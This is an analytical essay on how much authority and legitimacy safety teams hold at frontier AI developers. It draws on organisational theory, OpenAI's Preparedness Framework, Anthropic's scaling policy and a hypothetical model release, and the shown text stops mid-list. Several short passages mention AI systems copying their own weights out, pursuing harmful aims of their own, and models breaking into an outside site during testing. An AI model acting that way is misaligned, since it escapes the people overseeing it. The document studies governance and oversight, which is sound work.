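# Authority and legitimacy of safety teams in frontier AI companies and joint AI projects

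## What safety teams do, and what authority and legitimacy mean

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Its safety team is the staff who find, measure or reduce the risks of its models, whatever their unit is called. They produce evidence and warnings about models that others in the company want to train, use and sell. Their influence depends partly on authority, the power to decide what the company does, and partly on legitimacy, the belief among those affected that the team's judgements are proper and should be accepted.

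Developers set out much of this work in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Twelve companies issued frameworks after a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development, and that readers often cannot tell who makes the final decision or can veto it.

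### The staff and the decisions they try to influence

Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, and how to train it so that it does. Capability evaluators measure what a model could do if misused or left unsupervised, for instance by having it try to break into a test network. Safeguards staff build the filters and usage monitoring that hinder misuse. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They also guard against a model copying its own weights to an outside system. Policy staff write the safety framework, work out what evidence each threshold requires, and deal with regulators. In a small company one person may do several of these jobs.

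These groups supply different parts of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments such a case usually rests on: the model lacks the dangerous capability, controls would prevent harm even if it had the capability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Broadly, evaluators supply evidence for the first, safeguards and security staff for the second, and alignment researchers for the third. As models grow more capable, the first argument stops working and the case has to rely on the other two. But when the reviewers looked for the companies' mitigations against losing control of a model, they mostly found descriptions of open research directions.

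Safety staff try to influence four decisions. One is whether to start or continue a training run. Before a run begins, they have no model to test and can only use predictions from earlier models. Stopping a run partway wastes expensive computing time. Evaluators can learn more during a run by testing partly trained versions, and the regulatory proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends testing both during and after training.

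The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use a model before or without public release. It has no customers and often no launch date, so nothing triggers a review unless the company schedules one. External release is the decision outsiders see, but *Who Can Say No?*, a preprint about control over frontier AI (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), points out that it may be the last of hundreds of decisions. A safety team that enters only at the end inherits earlier choices about which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

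Withdrawal means taking back a released model or restricting it. A developer can do this while the model runs on its own servers, though doing so angers customers, but the developer cannot recall weights it has published. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over decisions such as publishing weights exists only if someone can intervene before the point of no return.

### Five decision rights

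A decision right is a recognised power over a particular decision. Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Kestrel on 1 June. On 20 May its evaluators find that Kestrel can discover and exploit flaws in common software with little help, and that the filter meant to block such requests misses one attack in five. The chief executive wants to launch on time, but the head of safety objects. Whether the launch goes ahead on time depends on which decision right she holds.

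| Right | What the head of safety can do about Kestrel | What the chief executive can do in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Approve the release, refuse it, or approve a version without the coding tools | Try to persuade her |
| Veto | Refuse the release, but not order a different one | Come back with a changed proposal |
| Delay | Hold the release until 15 June while her staff retest the filter | Launch on 15 June, whatever the retest finds |
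| Advise | Write that the filter is inadequate and recommend waiting | Launch on 1 June |
| Appeal | Take the decision to launch to a board committee that can reverse it | Defend the launch before the committee |

The difference between a veto and advice matters most when the two of them cannot agree. If the launch needs her consent, Kestrel is not released while they disagree, but if it needs only her opinion, the launch goes ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a person who can only recommend stopping or request a delay does not yet have control. They compare this with a rocket launch, where each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, even if others disagree.

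A right to delay a release falls between the two. The delay expires, so it cannot keep a model off the market permanently. But two weeks may matter a lot to a company whose rival is about to launch, so the head of safety can offer to waive the delay in return for a better filter.

The value of an appeal depends on who hears it, on what grounds, and whether the launch must wait for the decision. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers in research, sketches a university board that includes outside experts and could reverse a committee's veto for procedural or factual error. The same design at Kestrel's developer would let the *chief executive* appeal a safety veto, but he could not win merely because he weighed the risk differently. If the board could reverse vetoes on broader grounds, it would in effect be making the decision itself.

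The same person can hold different rights over different decisions. The head of safety might have a veto over release, a right to advise on internal deployment and no recognised role in the training run. Saying that a safety team "has a veto" is therefore not very informative without specifying which decisions the veto covers.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board that the top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. In the paper's model, a subordinate can gain real authority by being better informed. His superior can always overrule him, but she does better to go along with him if he knows much more than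 she does and their aims are not too far apart.

Kestrel's head of safety may in practice decide each launch even if she only has a right to advise, provided the chief executive cannot interpret the test results himself and trusts her aims. If she has a veto but the product group runs the tests and hands her a summary two days before the launch date, she will probably approve the launch. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to whoever prepared the proposal, and a small office that must review every release at a fast-moving company is likely to face both.

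*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* warns that a veto remains theoretical if people who use it face retaliation. Some bodies with strong powers also do not use the strongest ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse. It used many of them and voiced concern for years, but never took the most drastic step available before the bank collapsed in 2023.

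### Legitimacy and its three types

People comply with a safety team for reasons other than its formal powers. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate", judged by the norms and beliefs that a society or group has built up. Legitimacy in this sense depends on how an audience perceives the team, which may not match the quality of the team's work. "Generalized" means that the perception concerns the team as a whole, so one unpopular decision need not destroy its legitimacy.

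Most later research has followed this wording, according to *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote. He and Deephouse had already advised dropping "desirable" because it invites confusion with reputation and status. The advice suits safety teams, because an engineer may want the head of safety gone and still think she was entitled to make her ruling on Kestrel.

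Suchman distinguished three types of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. Kestrel's product manager accepts two weeks of testing because last year's tests caught a fault that would have lost him his largest customer. Moral legitimacy rests on the audience's belief that what the team does is right. Engineers who lose an argument with the evaluators may accept the result because the evaluators set the pass mark in advance, heard the objections and earn no bonus either way. Cognitive legitimacy rests on people understanding the arrangement and being so used to it that they don't question it. Nobody at the company asks why a model needs an evaluation report before launch, much as nobody asks why the accounts need an auditor.

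Of the three kinds of legitimacy, pragmatic support is the easiest to win and probably the first to be lost under pressure, since the product manager has reason to oppose the safety team as soon as a hold does more harm than the faults it prevents. Cognitive legitimacy would be the most valuable to a safety team and is the hardest for a new profession to get. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organisations that people passively accept from those that people have recently examined and found proper, and they consider the second group's legitimacy less secure, despite the approval. They add a fourth criterion, conformity with regulation, which matters more to safety teams as lawmakers begin to refer to safety frameworks.

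Colleagues, directors, governments and the public also apply different standards. A regulator may take a long list of blocked releases as proof of vigilance, while an investor takes it as proof of obstruction. Even within one audience, people's private opinions can differ from what the group accepts. Legitimacy researchers, recently including Thaler (2026), treat an individual's own judgement as a separate level from collective acceptance. An engineer who thinks the evaluations are worthless may comply for years because she believes everyone around her takes them seriously. If she learns that they share her opinion, compliance could collapse quickly.

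### Decoupling: the safety team as ceremony

Organisations also want legitimacy, and a safety team is one way to get it. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how the pursuit of legitimacy can leave a department with little connection to the work around it. Law, professional training and public opinion come to treat certain offices and procedures as signs of a properly run organisation. An organisation that adopts them gains support, money and protection against charges of negligence, whether or not they improve its work. But the rules behind them are general, and following them strictly would often get in the way of specific tasks. The organisation therefore keeps the structure but works without relying on it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

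The sociologists' own examples include safety departments. Once safety had become a public concern with its own professions and laws, companies needed safety rules, departments and programmes to avoid looking negligent. A no-smoking sign served that purpose whether or not anyone enforced it. The sociologists expected decoupling most where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools and research units. The safety of frontier models looks like such a case, since a safety team's best result is that no disaster happens.

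There are two reasons to be careful about using "decoupling" as an accusation. First, Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence people place in such structures is "in no way fraudulent", because staff and managers in a decoupled organisation mostly act in good faith, and this keeps it running. Looking for cynics is therefore a poor way to detect decoupling. Second, their article is theoretical. They offer propositions for others to test and take no position on whether loosely coupled organisations do better or worse overall.

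It does list several symptoms. Goals become vague, and activity replaces results, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Performance data disappear, inspection becomes a ritual, and people settle the real questions informally. At an AI developer, the symptoms would include a framework with no measurable threshold, a count of evaluations with no record of what they changed, and a review meeting held after the company has scheduled the launch event.

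Rosenbacke and colleagues, who apply the idea of decoupling to AI, argue that a convincing claim of control has to contain a named decision owner, a date from which the arrangement holds, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. They would rather read an honest admission that a company has never stopped anything than a description of its process. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative number. For Kestrel, one would want to know whether the head of safety's objection entered the record before or after the decision, whether anyone answered it in writing, and who could dismiss her for making it.

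The number of stops is harder to interpret. Frequent stops may mean that the team is vigilant, or that poor earlier work left too many problems for the final check to catch. A team that never blocks a release may have no real influence, or it may have shaped the model so early that nothing remained to block. The record of why people intervened is more useful than the total, but outsiders seldom see it. The four-part test is a proposal supported by arguments, and the preprint does not claim that theory shows its measures will work.

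Published documents help only a little in judging a safety team's authority. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The median score was 20 per cent, while a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve would score 75 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. These figures describe written commitments as of late 2025, and the reviewers warn that practice may differ. A company with a low score might still have a safety team that everyone obeys, and a decoupled organisation, whose formal policies don't match its practice, would be good at producing documents that score well.

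### Trusted without power, powerful without trust

A safety team can therefore have authority or legitimacy without having both. Suppose Kestrel's head of safety is a scientist whom colleagues, journalists and regulators all respect, but she only has the right to advise. Her memo is accurate and everyone believes it, but the company launches on 1 June because a competitor launched on 30 May.

A successor with a veto might be someone the engineers consider ignorant and arbitrary. He can block Kestrel on paper, but the engineers can divide the release into updates too small to need his signature, relabel it a research preview, or tell him only what he asks about. Aghion and Tirole give a reason to expect the engineers to withhold information: when aims diverge far enough, subordinates may communicate less with a superior who holds formal authority, because they fear what she will do with the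 information. A distrusted veto-holder risks losing the knowledge he needs to use his veto sensibly, and each ill-informed refusal gives the engineers another reason to work around him.

The trusted but powerless team is the harder of the two problems to notice. Its good reputation reassures the public and regulators and, according to Meyer and Rowan's argument, also shields the company from questions about its conduct. A developer could benefit a lot from employing such a team while ignoring its recommendations.

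## How a safety review becomes a release decision

OpenAI's published rules can show how a company might decide whether to release Kestrel, the imaginary model whose evaluators found trouble twelve days before its launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the company's safety framework, sets out these rules in some detail. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. In each, OpenAI looks for risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

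Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI commits not to release it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm, and the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the evidence.

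### From test scores to a recommendation

Suppose that OpenAI had built Kestrel. The framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, to internal AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, and to changes, such as publishing a model's weights, that make earlier reports out of date. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, SAG makes the final decision. SAG also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and determine which dangers the review considers. But almost everything SAG does after that is a recommendation.

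Testing starts with what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, automated tests that each have a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed a threshold. An attacker would try to get around a model's refusals, so the evaluators test a variant that seldom refuses and give it the best supporting software they have. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because outsiders may later find ways to get more out of it. Staff send SAG a Capabilities Report with the scores and anything that affects their interpretation.

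SAG can conclude that Kestrel has or has not crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might mean experts trying to make the model do harm, or a study by an outside evaluator. SAG weighs the scores alongside all the other evidence, including how good the tests were, so the scores alone don't settle its conclusion. This discretion is useful because a model can fall short of the warning score on a bad test and still be dangerous. It also allows someone to argue that a worrying score is an artefact, and the pressure to do so is probably greatest just before a launch.

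It would be hard to argue that Kestrel falls below High in cybersecurity. One definition of High is automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and Kestrel finds and exploits flaws in common software with little help. For a model rated High in this category, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment, in which the model pursues harmful aims of its own, before large-scale internal deployment. On paper, then, OpenAI could not roll Kestrel out across its own engineering staff during the launch debate unless the internal safeguards were in place.

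The next document is a Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to the safeguards meant to prevent it, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. They must also note any important limits of this information. In Kestrel's report, staff would include the fact that its filter misses one attack in five.

Nobody can tell from the framework whether that is good enough. The procedure has staff set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but OpenAI gives no figure, and it explicitly says the safeguards listed in an appendix are illustrations rather than a checklist. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, argues that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The commentary does consider version 2 better organised than its predecessor,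 and it credits OpenAI with taking misalignment during internal deployment seriously.

SAG itself has to judge whether the filter is adequate. It looks at the two reports and at what comparable models from other companies already make possible, and then it has three options:

1. It can find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk and recommend release.
2. It can ask for more testing of the safeguards.
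3. It can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones, or a different kind of release.

For Kestrel, the third option might mean launching without the coding tools, or only to customers whose identity OpenAI has checked. The second would send the filter back for the retest that the head of safety wanted. But requesting a retest doesn't by itself change the launch date. The reason is in an appendix about a page long.

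### What the chief executive may do with it

Appendix B of the framework gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to launch and whether to accept the risk that remains after the safeguards. It can reject SAG's recommendation or decide without SAG's participation, so OpenAI states that SAG has no ability to "filibuster".

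The last rule matters because a review body with no veto can often get its way by being slow, since people hesitate to launch while a report is outstanding. Appendix B prevents this. If SAG is still waiting for the retest on 1 June, the chief executive can launch without breaking any procedural rule.

The chief executive might still be breaking a substantive promise. OpenAI promises elsewhere in the framework not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it makes SAG responsible for assessing whether they do. If SAG finds that they don't and the chief executive releases Kestrel, either he has broken that promise or he has just reached a different judgement about the filter. Appendix B favours the second reading, since it lets him accept "any residual risks". The promise therefore binds the company, but the chief executive has the last word inside management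 on whether the company has kept it.

The chief executive also has a good deal of influence over the people who advise him. Leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision SAG needs to make, so a majority of members could not outvote a chair who thought Kestrel was ready. Leadership controls the resources for carrying out the framework, including any extra work on safeguards that SAG recommends. None of this proves that SAG's members defer to the chief executive. A respected chair who understands the evidence well could have a lot of real authority, for the reasons Aghion and Tirole give. But that authority would depend on the chief executive's trust, and Appendix B would be of little help if the chair lost that trust.

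The board oversees leadership and may reverse its decisions or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can look into the process, review decisions and demand reports. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the committee as "supposedly" having an effective right to approve the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. Appendix B does not require that disagreements between SAG and the chief executive go to the committee, or that a launch wait while the committee reviews them.

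OpenAI has a fast-track procedure for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for instance because researchers discover that a model is less safe than they had believed. It is not meant for releasing models sooner. OpenAI can ask SAG to process the report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. The procedure gives SAG no additional power, so even in an emergency the chair needs leadership's agreement to switch off a model.

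Under the framework, OpenAI documents the reports made to SAG, SAG's decision and the reasons for it. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, so an engineer at the company could find out that the chief executive had overruled SAG on Kestrel. The public probably could not, because the company promises to publish its reasoning for a major deployment but does not include SAG's recommendation in the list of things it will publish. This difference affects legitimacy because outsiders mostly have to assume that leadership takes SAG's advice, which employees can check.

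### Two clauses that narrow the advice

OpenAI also says that SAG "will strive" to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", provided they still reduce the risk. With Kestrel, this favours removing the coding tools over postponing the whole release.

There is a decent case for such a clause, since a safety team that stops whole launches over narrow faults will soon lose the cooperation it needs. But a reviewer often doesn't know early on how narrow a fault is. Kestrel's filter might miss one attack in five because of a single gap that takes a day to repair, or because the whole approach fails against a patient attacker. A reviewer who has to prefer the less disruptive remedy will tend to assume the first. The clause is limited, though, because the remedy must still reduce the risk and "will strive" is soft wording. I expect it to influence the tone of SAG's recommendations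 more than their content, but no published record shows whether it does.

The other clause concerns rivals. If a competitor releases a model as capable as Kestrel with a filter that misses half of all attacks, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models. It must first rigorously confirm what the competitor did. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. If OpenAI had previously required a filter that missed no more than one attack in fifty, it could relax the limit to one in five, and Kestrel would become fit for release without any improvement.

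The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This is plausible for a single capability that a rival already offers to everyone. It is weaker if the rival's model costs more, works less well or blocks abusive accounts quickly, because a second lax model then gives attackers something they did not have. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would set the level for the rest, and each of the others would stay a little above it. OpenAI included the "more protective" condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition only stops the company from matching its worst competitor and doesn't prevent a slow decline in safeguards.

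SAG also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary review, when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not require a public announcement for that step. A competitor's release could therefore lead SAG to judge Kestrel less strictly before anyone invoked the formal clause.

### What version 2 changed

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as in version 2, an advisory group made recommendations, leadership decided and the board could reverse the decision, but the release rule was different. Under the beta, OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical in each risk category, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower.

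In version 2, OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades, saying it had not used them in operating the framework. It also stopped re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every question on a test would get a low grade even if a determined attacker could get past the refusals. The Safeguards Report is more useful because it addresses whether an attacker could do so.

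Version 2 is better science, but it gives reviewers a less convenient rule to cite. Under the beta, a head of safety could point to Kestrel's high grade and the rule that a model with that grade could not be released. Under version 2, she has to persuade the chief executive that the safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and he can read the same evidence and disagree.

OpenAI made smaller changes at the same time. It removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other company policies, prioritised continuous testing over safety drills, and set out its approach to rivals' releases.

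### Astra arrives before the rewrite

When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it had no model at the Critical threshold and expected to update the framework again before it had one. If a model reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any, and the illustrative safeguards in the appendix were for High capability.

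The problem became real on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Version 2 of the framework was still in force, and OpenAI had not published the promised update.

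OpenAI can reasonably argue that it did not break its own rule, because the rule requires specified safeguards, not a new edition of the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, lists requirements for isolating Astra from the internet and from other systems. The company let some Astra training and testing continue where the work met those requirements, and kept a significant number of other workloads paused. However, the purpose of writing a standard in advance is to settle it before a finished model is waiting on it. OpenAI wrote this one within weeks of finding that it needed it, and until then SAG had no published Critical standard to hold leadership to.

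The August requirements included a kind of stop rule that Appendix B lacks. For models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model, OpenAI now monitors evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) that involves tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

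An unresolved alarm during training should stop the work, whereas an unfinished SAG review at the release stage leaves the chief executive free to proceed. Staff on duty, rather than an executive who has to weigh a launch date, hold the power to stop training or testing. The company may have been willing to give them this power because it covers only one training run or test, for as long as the alarm is open, and not a product's release.

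OpenAI announced in the same post that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing in July. OpenAI then argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

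No third version of the framework seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, goes beyond version 2 by describing two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external release. This partly closes the gap that allowed a model to enter internal use without anyone scheduling a review. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG, whereas in version 2 SAG reviews every deployment the framework covers. The new phrase might only reflect the larger number of reviews, most of them too minor for SAG, or it might make SAG's involvement optional. Until OpenAI publishes the new rules, Appendix B remains the fullest public statement of who decides.

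OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also relies on Appendix B for the details of deployment governance. It sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The two documents are also amended differently. SAG, several named officers or executive leadership may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process. The board's safety committee oversees material changes, which OpenAI must publish with reasons within 30 days. Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the ordinary procedure, in which SAG recommends and leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore rewrite the rules that govern his own release decisions, though the board can reverse him.

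### Anthropic's officer and its pledge to pause

Anthropic, another frontier developer, gives the central role to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to see that the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, staff wrote a capability report on each model that might have crossed a threshold and, if it had, a report on the safeguards. The chief executive and the officer then decided together whether to go ahead. If they chose to proceed, they first had to share the decision and the reports with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect some of the directors.

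This would have required a second signature for Kestrel's release. Read literally, the policy did not let the chief executive launch over the officer's objection, but it had no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. Jared Kaplan, who held the officer's post in 2025, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. That gave him standing with engineers that a compliance officer might never acquire, but also a large stake in the company's success.

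The policy's best-known feature was Anthropic's promise, made in the first edition in 2023, to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies by an organisation that tests AI models, found conditions for stopping development and deployment in all three. Anthropic's promise had become the most prominent commitment of this kind when the company withdrew it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. As Semafor reported that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

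Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pledge was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. It argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the others would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company had adopted the pledge hoping that governments and rivals would take up similar rules, but they had not done so to the extent it wanted. It now publishes regular risk reports and safety roadmaps with goals for its own work instead.

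Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *TIME* that he worried about a gradual build-up of danger with no single moment that sets off an alarm. His objection applies even if Anthropic acted in good faith. A fixed threshold is useful because people agree on it before they know what it will require them to give up. With regular reports, however candid, the company still decides each time whether the situation is bad enough to act on.

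Both arguments have merit. The company is probably right that a lone pause would do little if several rivals were weeks behind. But a decision to pause used to depend mainly on evidence from evaluators and safeguards staff, who can judge better than anyone else in the company whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Under the new condition, it also depends on whether Anthropic leads its competitors by a significant margin. Safety staff have no special insight into that, because it depends on rivals' secret models, computing supplies and sales, which executives know more about.

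Anthropic's pledge differed less from OpenAI's policy than the publicity around it suggested. OpenAI's policy lets the company reduce particular safeguards when a competitor has behaved worse, and a footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained a similar provision. A competitor's actions could therefore weaken a safety team's case at either company.

### Who signs at the other developers

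Five other developers published frameworks in 2025 that describe the decision more briefly. Google DeepMind's February framework requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. It names several internal councils as examples of such a body. A council can resist a single impatient executive more easily than an adviser can, but because these are only examples, an outsider cannot tell which council would rule on Kestrel.

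Microsoft separates the recommendation from the decision most clearly. Staff argue in writing that they have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and executive officers or their delegates decide whether to accept the argument. At Amazon, evaluators who find that a model has crossed a critical threshold report to the senior vice-president of the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice-president has the strongest reason of the three to want a launch, and would find it harder to withhold a report that the other two also receive. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes the final decision.

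Under Meta's February 2025 framework, reviewers from several disciplines examine the remaining risk, and a leadership team can ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's August 2025 framework is the vaguest of the five on this point. The company planned to give each main area of risk a "risk owner" responsible for reducing it, but gave much less detail on how an owner's objection would affect a launch.

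Companies revise these texts often, so the table gives the date of each. The Anthropic row describes the procedure before the February 2026 rewrite.

| Developer and text | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Evaluation staff, then SAG | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Evaluation and safeguards staff | The same staff, through their reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate right; board and Trust learn of the decision first |
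| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Evaluation staff | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body, such as an internal safety council | Not specified |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Evaluation staff | Staff who prepare the deployment case | Executive officers or delegates | Not specified |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation staff | Not specified | Senior leadership | Not specified |
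| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | The same reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not specified in detail | Risk owners, by implication | Not specified | Not specified |

In the last column, "not specified" means that the head of safety has no written route for appealing a decision to the people who could change it. To reach them, she would have to bypass the chief executive on her own initiative. The decision isn't necessarily final, because a board can normally overrule its executives whether or not a safety framework says so.

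## Advice and veto compared

At most of these developers, safety staff recommend and somebody else decides, as with OpenAI's advisory SAG. How much control the staff lose depends on what the chief executive can find out without them and whether he believes them. Two economic models help to estimate this, though neither is about AI companies, and the numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

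### An adviser who knows more than the boss

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. Here the superior is the company's leadership, the subordinate is its safety team, and the projects are ways of handling Kestrel, such as launching all of it or launching it without the coding tools. Leadership has probability E of learning what every option would lead to, and the team has probability e. Each otherwise learns nothing.

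If leadership knows the facts, it picks the option it likes best, whatever the team recommends. If only the team knows them, leadership follows the team's recommendation. The team's real authority is the probability of this second case, e(1 − E), where e is the probability that the team knows the facts and E is the probability that leadership does.

Suppose the evaluators nearly always work out what Kestrel can do (e = 0.9), while the executives can rarely judge for themselves (E = 0.3). The team then controls the decision with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, even though it has no formal power. If leadership hires its own technical advisers and E rises to 0.8, the team's real authority falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, although its work is as good as before. If a shorter test period halved e, it would also halve the team's real authority in either case.

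| Team's chance of knowing (e) | Leadership's chance of knowing (E) | Team controls the outcome as adviser, e(1 − E) | Team controls it with the right to decide, e | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.45 | 0.385 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

A well-informed team that only advises an ignorant chief executive has more control (0.63) than a team that makes the decision itself but has had half the time to test (0.45). The right to decide matters only when both sides know the facts and disagree about what to do, so it matters most at a company whose chief executive understands the evaluations. With e = 0.9, it adds 0.27 to the team's control if E is 0.3, and 0.72 if E is 0.8.

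The last column is the most worrying for a developer with a launch date. In the model, nothing happens when nobody knows the facts, because a blind choice might turn out very badly. At Kestrel's developer, however, the launch goes ahead unless someone stops it, so halving the test time would raise the chance of a blind launch from 7 to 38.5 per cent.

Haste also reduces how much both sides investigate. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior investigates less and approves more when a better product is about to reach the market, which should help an adviser. But they take the subordinate's search time as given, and a rushed launch shortens that too. If the rush cut E to 0.1 and e to 0.45, the team's real authority would fall from 0.63 to 0.405.

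The table also holds e constant when E changes, but in the full model e falls as E rises, because the subordinate works less hard if he expects his superior to overrule him. If the cost of effort rises with its square, an increase in E from 0.3 to 0.8 would cut e from 0.9 to about 0.26, and the team's real authority would be 0.05 instead of 0.18. Safety researchers who work from conviction would probably not cut their effort that much, though some might leave.

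The calculation assumes that leadership follows an informed team when leadership itself knows nothing. Aghion and Tirole explain in a footnote that this follows from the payoffs they chose, under which the superior likes the subordinate's favourite project at least as much as doing nothing. A chief executive who believes that safety staff would hold back any model may prefer launching without information to taking their advice, in which case the 0.63 falls to zero.

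### How much a cautious adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different aims. In the standard example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, the number is the danger that Kestrel poses, the sender is the safety team, and the receiver is leadership. Leadership chooses a level of precaution and wants it to equal the danger, while the team wants it higher by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and its ideal. Only the team knows the danger, both sides know b, and leadership cannot check what the team says.

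The team cannot credibly report the exact number. If leadership took its reports at face value and b were 0.05, the team would report a danger of 0.40 as 0.45. Leadership would learn to subtract 0.05, and the team would then have a reason to add more. Sobel and Crawford showed that the sender can reveal only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such an equilibrium exists and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

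With b = 0.05, the team can send at most three distinct warnings:

- "Low" means a danger below about 0.13, and leadership sets precautions at 0.07.
- "Medium" means a danger between 0.13 and 0.47, and leadership sets them at 0.30.
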